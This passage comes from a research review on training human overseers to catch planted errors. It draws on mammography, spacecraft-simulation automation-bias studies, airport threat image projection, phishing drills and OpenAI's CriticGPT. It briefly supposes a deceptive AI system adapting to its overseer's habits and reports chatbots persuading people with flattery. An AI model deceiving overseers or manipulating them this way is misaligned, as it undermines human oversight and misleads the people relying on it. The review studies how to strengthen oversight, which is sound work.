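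Talbot and colleagues also used the technique to make some of the animal photographs harder to recognise, for comparison. But none of the people learning new categories practised on images made harder. The study therefore shows only that novices learned more from unusually clear cases than from ordinary ones, and leaves open whether harder cases would have helped or hindered them. Together with the failure of Sha and colleagues' novices to learn the subtlest tumours, this fits the earlier advice to keep the subtlest flaws for trainees who have already improved.

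Clear examples can also hide normal variation. At high strength, the enhancement turned harmless moles into similar smooth blobs. This emphasizes a real difference from melanoma, which tends to have an irregular border, but it hides how varied harmless moles are. Someone who trained only on such images might flag every slightly uneven mole. Similarly, a set of very obvious planted errors could give trainees too narrow an idea of what sound work looks like.

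### How far images resemble text and code

Medical images suit this kind of training because the correct diagnosis is often known. In Wells and colleagues' test set, a biopsy had confirmed every cancer, and at least two senior radiologists had agreed on each healthy case over two rounds of screening. The clinicians who checked AI-written arguments for FindTheFlaws had no comparable way to settle disagreements.

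Teachers can also generate any number of images of rare diseases without exposing patients' records. Zakka, Saheb and colleagues (2020), in *MammoGANesis*, developed a mammogram generator for teaching partly because legal and technical obstacles make real images hard to obtain. Pesapane, D'Amelio and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging*, note that a teacher can show the same lesion in fatty and dense breasts, or adjust the difficulty to a trainee's weaknesses. They warn that a generator reproduces any bias in the images it learned from.

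Experts still have to check what the generator produces. In the pilot study *Investigating the Potential of Generative AI Clinical Case-Based Simulations on Radiography Education*, lecturers reviewed twelve generated images and approved five for the curriculum. They wanted more testing before using the system fully.

The comparison with text and code fails because the evidence of a flaw lies in different places. Sha and colleagues' novices could detect a tumour from a small patch of the X-ray because the evidence was right next to it. The faulty line in the payroll function, however, is wrong only because of what another line does, so finding it takes reasoning about how the parts fit together. There is little reason to expect practice at seeing contrasts to improve that reasoning.

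An AI-written report can also be wrong in ways that no course has listed, whereas the trainee orthoptists had to choose between five diseases and a healthy eye, all of which their course had shown them. A deceptive AI system might also adapt to its overseer's habits, which a tumour cannot do.

Practice also takes much longer when the overseer has to read and reason. The orthoptists finished their course in 53 minutes on average, or about five seconds for each of the 600 images. The FindTheFlaws clinicians typically spent 29 minutes on a question, and at that rate 600 practice items would take 290 hours.

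## Controlled experiments with AI tools that err on purpose during training

An overseer often sees a tool's advice alongside the work. Radiology software suggests a rating for a mammogram, and a doctor may ask a chatbot for a diagnosis before settling on one. A trainer can plant a flaw in this advice, so that the trainee has to notice when a tool that is usually right is wrong. Two tendencies make this difficult. Automation bias is following a tool's wrong advice, or overlooking a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Complacency, which is checking the tool too little, is one cause of automation bias, but people can also check everything and still follow bad advice.

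Expertise only partly protects people against wrong AI suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Training with deliberate failures instead lets trainees see the tool fail before they come to rely on it.

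### Faults that set off no alarm

Psychologists tested this kind of training long before chatbots. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with help from an automated aid. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, the aid normally sounded an alarm, named the fault and listed the repairs. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. Two small side tasks competed with this checking for their attention.

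The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly during training. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last fault of the session.

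| Behaviour in the test | Warned only | Warned, and trained with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge checks per minute when no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Most students who had only been warned were unprepared for the first silent failure, while most of those who had experienced two failures in practice were prepared. Each group had about a dozen people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The warned-only group had caught up by the second missed fault, presumably because the first had taught them the same lesson. This training is therefore very valuable where the first failure could be a disaster, and much less so where early failures do little harm and people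 soon find out about them.

Practice on missed faults did not help students with the false diagnosis. Both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the aid instead gave false diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the gauges any more closely while the alarm was quiet. Bahner and colleagues conclude that trainees need to experience a failure of each of the aid's functions.

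Another experiment trained 45 people on a similar simulation for three and a half hours and tested them a week later. Depending on their group, they trained with a repair system that worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or missed them. People who had trained on missed faults were very prone to follow a false diagnosis. The groups also trusted the system to different degrees after training, but those differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

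This result weakens the hope that a few planted errors will make overseers generally alert. A trainer could cover both of the life-support aid's main functions, but a language model can fail in many more ways.

### Looking without seeing

Checking more doesn't always catch more errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two further experiments on a revised version of the simulation. In one of them, 18 students followed a false diagnosis. Seven had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, so a supervisor who saw only the log of clicks would have thought they were doing their job, but the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error had slowed down over the readings that didn't fit, whereas those who missed it spent no longer on them than usual. Manzey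 and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing.

The other experiment tested whether one early failure helps. Half of its 88 students got a false diagnosis at the start of the session. They would have found out it was wrong, because the warning light stays red after a mistaken repair. Everyone then got either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. Only 2 of the 44 students who had already seen a failure followed this last diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. The apparent effect is large, but it rests on only 11 mistakes, and an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.05.

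The effect on checking was smaller. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks, and the rest made 92.0%. The early failure may also have made people pay more attention to the readings they opened, but the experiment can't establish this.

Immediately after the final decision, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the false diagnosis, six had not opened all the right readings. Four had opened them but couldn't report them correctly, and three of those four recalled a normal gas flow when it was much too low. One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 who had caught the error, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked. A trainer could adapt this method by asking trainees to write down what the evidence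 shows before they accept or reject the advice.

An earlier review by Parasuraman and the same laboratory's Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments unless "prevent" means "eliminate". In both the 2008 and 2012 studies, experiencing failures reduced errors, at least for failures of the same kind, but some trained people still made errors.

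The simulation also makes oversight easier than it is in most AI settings. A few gauge readings usually settle whether a diagnosis is right, so a student who becomes suspicious and looks carefully will get the right answer. Somebody who doubts a chatbot's legal argument has no such readings to check it against. Even in the simulation, students checked less when checking took real effort. For the most complicated faults, they had to adjust the system and watch what happened, and those with the most automated aid tended to skip that step.

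### Doctors who had been taught about AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

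Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the controls on those three, it averaged about 62% on the other three, about 23 points below the controls. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted the advice.

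Twenty hours of instruction did not fully protect these doctors. But every doctor in the trial had the training, so there is no way to tell whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

As described, the training also did not consist mainly of practice on planted errors with feedback. The trial's entry rules, listed in DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, did require some hands-on practice in evaluating content, so some doctors may have worked on flawed answers. But that is much less practice than reviewing dozens of flawed answers and learning each time what they had missed. The trial is good evidence against relying on a general AI course but weak evidence against training on planted flaws.

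The size of the loss is also hard to interpret because no group worked without AI. A doctor who spotted an error and rejected the advice still had to solve the case alone, while a doctor in the control group could follow good advice. Some of the 14-point loss may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. A third group of doctors working without AI would have separated the two effects.

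Results from other general courses are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons on AI improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short AI course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

### How many errors experts catch without practice

The *EduPanel* study gives a rough baseline for experts. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were planted errors, each at least two points away from the judge's real score.

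If a clear disagreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the judge's sound scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, which means the experts were reluctant to object. With the same d′ and no bias for or against objecting, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and objected to about 29% of the sound scores. A rise of that size in the hit rate after training could therefore come from greater suspicion alone.

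The experts caught bigger errors more often, spotting 29% of those that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught unearned praise (51%) more often than unearned criticism (40%). Missing nearly half of the four-point errors is remarkable, because four points is the largest possible error on a five-point scale. However, teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts' unaided ratings agreed only moderately.

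The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the judge's score was a planted error, and in 17% of cases where it was sound. They had already scored each video unaided, so leaving that score alone was often the right response to an error. Scoring first probably also made the errors easier to catch than in ordinary work, where people tend to see the AI system's answer before forming their own.

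Nobody in this study received training, so it can't show whether practice helps. But it would make a good first test for a trial that did train people, because it includes both planted errors and sound outputs.

### Practice with an AI adviser that argues back

Teachers have started to use flawed AI answers as exercises. *Spot the Error* (Moghaddam, 2025) describes a linguistics class in which students look for mistakes in an AI-written answer, explain them and use the course materials to correct them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked with a chatbot. Such lessons may well be useful, but it would take a controlled comparison to show whether they improve error detection.

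The closest recent experiments tested whether people learn how far to trust an AI adviser, which is a slightly different question. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, so that in the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the participant's group. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence the model still had.

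When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the good record and 48% for the bad one. Participants without feedback had not learned to distrust a model that was wrong in all four earlier conversations, which strengthens the case for prompt feedback.

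However, these participants did not learn to recognise a bad argument. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants, a model that had been right four times moved people's confidence towards its answer by an estimated 45 points, and by 46 points when that answer was false. Across the experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people started out very confident. In signal detection terms, the feedback changed how readily people accepted this adviser's answers (their criterion) but did little to help them tell true answers from false ones (their discrimination). That may be all one can expect from five questions on unrelated subjects, since learning the answer to a puzzle about a canoe helps little with a puzzle about a lottery.

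Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation was much more persuasive than a hint giving only the model's answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The aid on the simulated spacecraft only displayed a diagnosis, whereas a chatbot can answer a careful overseer's objections. Overseers of chatbots may need practice in keeping a correct judgment when the system argues against it, which the older experiments never tested.

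Even immediate feedback can fail, and *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In the first, people's beliefs about an AI system change too little or not at all. In the second, their beliefs change but they keep relying on the system as before. Someone who hasn't noticed that a tool is often wrong might benefit from a running total of its errors, while someone who knows this but still accepts its advice needs help deciding what to do instead.

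People who are given bad AI advice without explanation may learn to repeat its mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) describes experiments in which people classified tissue samples with a system that was consistently wrong about one ambiguous type, and then without it. Vicente and Matute had earlier found that people kept repeating such a system's mistakes after the advice stopped. In the 2026 experiments, a warning about AI error reduced this effect, though a warning alone had left most students on the simulated spacecraft unprepared for the first silent failure.

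### What distrust costs

A good tool's advice is mostly right, so a course that makes people reject it more often will also make them miss correct answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which human judgment seemed most needed. Seeing the AI model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 points on the questions the model answered correctly. On those it got wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly from working unaided, though people who saw the model's output still adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People trained to ignore the model would have lost the 17-point gain.

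*EduPanel* describes a biology video that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge noticed the mistake.

Some arithmetic shows how the balance depends on the tool. Suppose that training raises the share of wrong advice an overseer rejects from 40% to 80%, while the share of right advice they reject rises from 5% to 10%. This is real learning, with d′ going from about 1.4 to 2.1. Suppose also that an overseer who rejects the advice works out the answer alone and gets it right 80% of the time. Over 10,000 pieces of advice, the training has these effects:

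| | Tool right 95% of the time | Tool right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong advice rejected | 200 | 40 |
| Mistakes avoided as a result | 160 | 32 |
| Extra right advice rejected | 475 | 495 |
| Mistakes introduced as a result | 95 | 99 |
| Net change in correct answers | +65 | −67 |

The same course helps with the less reliable tool and does harm with the more reliable one, even though the overseer has become better at telling good advice from bad. The course could still be worthwhile if the tool's rare mistakes are much more serious than the overseer's. It would also help if overseers checked further when in doubt, instead of replacing the advice with their own answer.

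The process-control experiments suggest that trust recovers slowly. After a single false diagnosis, the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment needed about 20 correct ones before their stated trust returned to its starting level. They kept checking at the higher level even as their trust recovered, which is close to ideal. The experiment did not measure how often they rejected correct diagnoses, so it is unknown whether the extra vigilance led to more of these errors.

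Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable that participants distrusted only the function that had failed. Practice on one kind of error, then, need not make a tool less useful for everything else. A course could show trainees where a tool is reliable as well as where it fails.

The error rate in training also matters. The aid missed one fault in five during Bahner and colleagues' training, and half of the cases in the physicians' trial contained bad advice. People who practise at such rates may expect far more errors than a good tool makes. When errors are rare in later work, the low-prevalence effect makes each one easier to miss.

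## Field evidence from test items planted in live work

Some employers plant test items in people's real work. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, companies send their staff fake phishing emails, and firms that pay people online to label data include questions with known answers. These schemes involve far more people, over far longer periods, than most of the experiments described so far. But employers often run them to monitor staff, so the records are more useful for seeing who performs well than for judging whether planted items improve anyone's performance.

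### Why people miss rare targets

The main psychological reason for planting items in live work is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe early experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched simulated X-rays of luggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold.

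Missing rare targets can be a sensible response to the odds. If an inspector counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and p is the prevalence, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For an inspector with a d′ of 2, the best criterion is 0 when half of the items contain a target, which gives a hit rate of 84%. When only 2% do, the best criterion is about 1.95, and the hit rate falls to 17%. The inspector is just as able to tell targets from harmless items, but most items that look slightly suspicious are now harmless. An airport can't accept so many misses, because a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary bag search, so it needs officers to stay more suspicious than the odds alone would justify.

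People do seem to shift their criterion in this way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets and searches where about half the items had one. People's criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while the change in discrimination was small and not statistically significant. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because the least precise studies found the largest effects, which is a common sign that weaker results went unpublished.

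Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after every item. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that a harmless item was harmless, so people learn to expect harmless items. Prompt feedback, which helped in many of the training experiments, could therefore make an overseer less watchful if nearly all the work is sound.

Wolfe and colleagues used the same mechanism in the other direction. Their volunteers searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which held a target, and got no feedback. The researchers interspersed ten blocks of 40 bags in which half the bags held a target and the volunteers did get feedback. The volunteers then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes this as the only one of the team's seven remedies that raised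 detection of rare targets. The method also raised false alarms, and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same.

Chen and Howe report better results from two later studies of professionals, one of cervical cancer screeners and one of airport officers. Both groups became more willing to flag items after a short run of items in which targets were common, and their d′ rose too. But the effect wears off within a few dozen items.

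Chen and Howe mixed planted targets in throughout the task to make their effect last. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram. Chen and Howe tested whether one reader per image would do as well if the time saved were spent on planted images. Volunteers searched noisy pictures for a faint letter T, which was present in 4% of them. For single readers, planted pictures raised the prevalence to 44%. These volunteers knew about the planted pictures and got feedback on them. They took longer to decide that a picture had no target (22.8 seconds instead of 13.5) and found more targets, but they probably also raised more false alarms. In a second experiment, with blurred discs resembling tumours, hits and false alarms both rose, and sensitivity (d′) was about the same as under double reading. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so a modest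 improvement could have gone unnoticed, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Becker and colleagues, by contrast, raised the hit rate with planted Ts without adding false alarms. Their Ts were in plain view and unmistakable once someone looked at them. Eye tracking showed that planting targets reduced the share of targets people never looked at from 17.8% to 12.5%. People looked first at letters resembling the target they had most often seen planted, and did not examine more letters overall. Reviewing a proof is probably closer to Chen and Howe's task, since a reviewer can read the faulty line and still be unsure whether it is wrong.

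The low-prevalence effect also occurs in real clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. The session differed from clinical work in ways besides prevalence, such as having no patients to recall for unnecessary tests. Chen and Howe see both a fall in d′ and a shift in criterion in the data, and *How one block of trials influences the next* likewise describes the low-prevalence effect as "largely, but not entirely" a criterion shift.

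Raising the overall number of targets may not be enough, because people seem to keep track of how common each kind is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a game with 78 illegal items to find spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In one of Wolfe's experiments, showing a water bottle in 44% of the displays did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

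### How airports plant threats

Threat image projection is the largest and best-documented scheme for planting items in live work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of threats. The airport in their study had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, mostly of bombs, with each object shown from four angles.
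2. As a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software occasionally picks a threat at random and projects it onto the X-ray at a random position. Airports usually do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
3. The officer inspects the image and presses a button if anything looks like a prohibited item.
4. The screen immediately shows whether the software had projected a threat. If it had, the officer examines the bag again without the projection, since there might be a real threat too. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
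5. The software records each projected threat as a hit or a miss. The airport then works out each officer's hit rate, often over six months.
6. Officers who score below a threshold must have extra training under European Union rules. Some airports also reward or penalise officers according to their scores.

The fourth step solves the problem of removing planted flaws from live work. A projected gun was never in the bag, and its image disappears as soon as the officer responds. Anyone who planted a bug in a company's code would have to remove it before the code reached customers, even if the reviewer had approved the code.

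Officers who only ever see projected threats may get into the habit of assuming that a bag is safe once the screen shows that nothing was projected. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited objects through the checkpoint.

### How well the scores measure skill

Two equally skilled officers can get different scores because one happened to see easier images. Buser and colleagues studied how many projected threats it takes for these differences in difficulty to even out, using records of 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The software there projected a threat onto 2.9% of bags.

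They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between officers:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Reliability runs from 0, where scores are pure luck, to 1, where luck plays no part. To estimate it, the researchers randomly split each officer's results in half, calculated a hit rate for each half, and checked how closely the two rates agreed across officers. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

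A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, then says how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability:

r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

The formula matched the airport's data closely. In the first six months, 93 projected threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling that number would raise reliability to about 0.82, and reaching 0.9 would take 357 per officer.

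A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for comparing groups, such as officers using old and new equipment. Buser and colleagues say that decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The average officer saw 345 projected threats every six months, so most scores were reliable enough for comparing groups early in the study, but many were not reliable enough for decisions about individuals.

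The scores became less reliable as officers got better at the test. In the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 projected threats, and reaching 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any officer saw. The average hit rate had risen above 90%, so good officers could score only slightly higher than average ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Scores from a set of planted flaws that is reused for years will probably become less reliable in the same way.

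A reliable score could still be measuring the wrong thing, such as an eye for odd-looking projections. Officers at one airport thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests on 468 officers. (The paper also gives figures of 1,194 tests and 474 officers, but only 1,184 and 468 produce its stated average of 2.53 tests per officer.)

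Officers found the real object in 79% of the tests. For each standard deviation higher an officer scored on projection, the odds of success were about 1.46 times as high (95% confidence interval roughly 1.25 to 1.72). An officer one standard deviation above average would find about 85% of the objects, and an officer one standard deviation below would find about 72%. Test difficulty mattered much more. The odds of success in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest.

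This is good evidence that planted items can measure a skill that matters for finding real ones. But it comes from a single airport, and an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another. Officers also had higher hit rates on projections than in covert tests, so a score of 90% on projections doesn't mean an officer would catch 90% of real threats.

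High scorers may simply flag more bags, which would raise both scores, so the result also doesn't show that they are better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. The software kept no usable record of false alarms, partly because officers also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Some systems show complete images of fictional bags, some of them harmless, so that airports can count false alarms too.

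### Whether officers learn from planted threats

Officers' hit rates on projected threats rose over the four years. The officers may have learned to find threats, or they may have become familiar with the library, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of it each year. Hiring and outside training could also have raised the average. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

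Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that had adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. Officers there also said the projections made the work more engaging. The rise in detection is more direct evidence of a benefit, although other differences between the airports could have contributed to it. A stronger test would randomly vary how many projections each officer sees, then compare the officers' results in covert tests, including their false alarms.

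There is much better evidence that officers can learn from artificial threats when they practise away from the checkpoint. X-Ray Tutor, a program from Schwaninger's research group, shows officers bags with and without threats and tells them after each one whether they were right. It starts with threats in plain view, then rotates them, hides them behind other objects and puts them in more cluttered bags as the officer improves. It also pairs threats with bags in new combinations each time, so officers can't succeed by memorising whole images.

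Koller, Drury and Schwaninger (2009), in *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, compared 98 working officers who had used the training program for six months with 95 who had not. Both groups then judged 256 images, half of which contained a threat. The trained officers had a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate, so they had not simply become more suspicious. The difference was largest for bombs. Training affected the time officers took to recognise an object and decide about it more than the time they took to search the bag. The officers took the test only after the training, so some of the difference could have existed beforehand.

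A fuller trial of the program, with 372 officers at two mid-sized European airports, included a test at the start. At each airport, one group used X-Ray Tutor for about 20 minutes a week and the other was meant to spend the same time on an ordinary training program. Half of the threats in the test also appeared in X-Ray Tutor, though in different bags. The other half did not, but each resembled one that did. The table gives the improvement in d′ after three months, in standard deviations.

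| Group | Threats included in X-Ray Tutor | Similar threats not included |
|---|---|---|
| First airport, X-Ray Tutor | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| First airport, ordinary program | No significant change | No significant change |
| Second airport, X-Ray Tutor | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| Second airport, ordinary program | 0.24 | 0.32 |

By this measure, around three-quarters of the improvement carried over to threats the officers had not practised on. Bombs had been the hardest threats to detect at the start, but after six months officers who used X-Ray Tutor detected them as well as they detected guns. The trial meets most of the requirements for a good test of training, because it had a comparison group that also practised, test items without threats and a measure of discrimination. The comparison also shows that practice on planted flaws can lead to almost no improvement. The ordinary program at the first airport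 had fewer threats, showed them from fewer angles and did not adapt to the officer, but the trial can't show which of these differences mattered.

The transfer was narrow, since every new threat resembled one used in training. Detection of knives improved least, perhaps because the new knives didn't look enough like the earlier ones. In earlier laboratory work by Smith and colleagues, performance dropped sharply when new objects from the same categories replaced the ones people had practised on. The test took place during the training period, so it doesn't show how long the skill would last without practice.

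*Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes a way to train screeners without anticipating every threat. Novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of harmless item that passengers often carry, and could then search simulated bags effectively by ruling out the items they recognised. The equivalent for an overseer would be to study a great deal of sound work, so that unfamiliar kinds of error stand out.

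### Simulated phishing

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks on a link in one sees a page explaining which signs they missed. This trains people on flaws planted in their live work, but large trials have found little or no benefit.

Lain and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The explanatory page did not make employees more resistant to later phishing emails, and in some cases it seemed to make them more susceptible. Perhaps some took the page as a sign that the company would catch dangerous emails for them. Warnings attached to suspicious emails helped, much as a one-line instruction helped the code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiments. A button for reporting suspicious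 emails also helped, because a few alert employees could reveal an attack on everyone.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Those who received training after clicking fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than those who received none. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

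These results look very different from those of the X-Ray Tutor trial. Several differences between the two kinds of programme could explain this, the most obvious being the amount of practice. Hospital staff got little more than one planted email a month, whereas an officer using X-Ray Tutor saw 150 to 300 images in a single session.

Phishing exercises also give much less feedback than X-Ray Tutor, which shows officers whether they were right about each image, including the harmless ones. In a typical phishing exercise, only people who click get the lesson, so employees who delete the planted email, or delete a genuine one by mistake, learn nothing from doing so. Those who do click get the lesson while they are trying to do something else. At UC San Diego Health, most people spent a minute or less on the lesson page.

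Officers have a stronger motive to learn than nurses, since finding threats is their job and a poor score can send them for retraining. Officers also inspect every bag to decide whether it is safe, while nurses read email to find out about shifts and patients and don't check each message for signs of fraud. Professional reviewers of AI-made work resemble the officers in this respect, but people who use an AI system to get through other work are more like the nurses.

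Phishing exercises also make poor tests of individuals. If a phishing email were as informative about an employee as a projected threat was about an officer in the first six months of Buser and colleagues' study, scores from ten emails would have a reliability of only about 0.2. An employer who used those scores to choose people for retraining would mostly choose people who had been unlucky.

### Computer-made test items for online workers

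Companies that pay large numbers of people online to label data often mix in "gold" items, which are tasks with known answers. Writing these by hand is slow, and workers who see the same ones repeatedly can learn to recognise them. In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson and colleagues (2011) had a program make them instead. It took data already known to be correct and introduced the kinds of error that workers tended to miss. Workers who got a gold item wrong saw feedback about that specific mistake.

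Oleson and colleagues used a program to produce planted flaws in bulk and choose them to match people's weaknesses. They report that this improved the quality of the finished work and reduced the labour needed to manage it. Their method is an early version of the approach now possible with language models.

However, gold items can raise a crowd's average results without improving anyone's ability to spot errors, because they also let a company remove careless workers and discourage the rest from answering at random. To separate learning from selection, a company could give only some workers feedback on their gold items, keep everyone in both groups, and compare the groups' work on ordinary items.

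### Planting flaws in an AI overseer's queue

An employer could measure overseers by planting flaws in the AI-made work they review, but this would probably be slow, judging by the airport's figures. At a prevalence of 2.9%, an overseer has to review about 3,450 items to see 100 planted flaws. An airport officer can do that quickly because each bag takes seconds. An overseer working at the pace of the FindTheFlaws clinicians would need nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

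Planting flaws more often would shorten this, but it would use up review time and might increase false alarms, as it did for Chen and Howe's volunteers. For slow and difficult work, pooling results across a team makes more sense than scoring each person. The planted flaws could then show whether a new tool or procedure helps, or which kinds of error the whole team tends to miss.

Planted flaws would do more to keep overseers attentive when the AI system rarely errs. If a tenth of its work is flawed, overseers already see errors regularly, and a few more will hardly change what they expect. If it errs once in a thousand items, planting flaws in 3% of them means that about 30 of every 31 flaws are planted. That should keep overseers more alert, but they would learn what errors look like almost entirely from the generator's flaws.

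## Machine-learning experiments that train AI critics on planted flaws

Researchers can train an AI model on tens of thousands of planted flaws, then retrain it without one part of the training to see what that part contributed. Neither is practical with human trainees. The method developed through two studies that OpenAI researchers published in 2024. People planted the flaws used to train a critic called CriticGPT, and a language model planted those in the prover-verifier experiment.

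### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on human judgments. People compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works badly if the people miss mistakes. To help them, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model to write code reviews. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

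1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written and edited it to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor ran an existing AI critic on the altered code three times, to check that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project.
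4. The same contractor compared four reviews of the altered code, three by AI models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rated whether each review mentioned the planted bug, missed anything serious or complained about problems that didn't exist, and how good it was overall.
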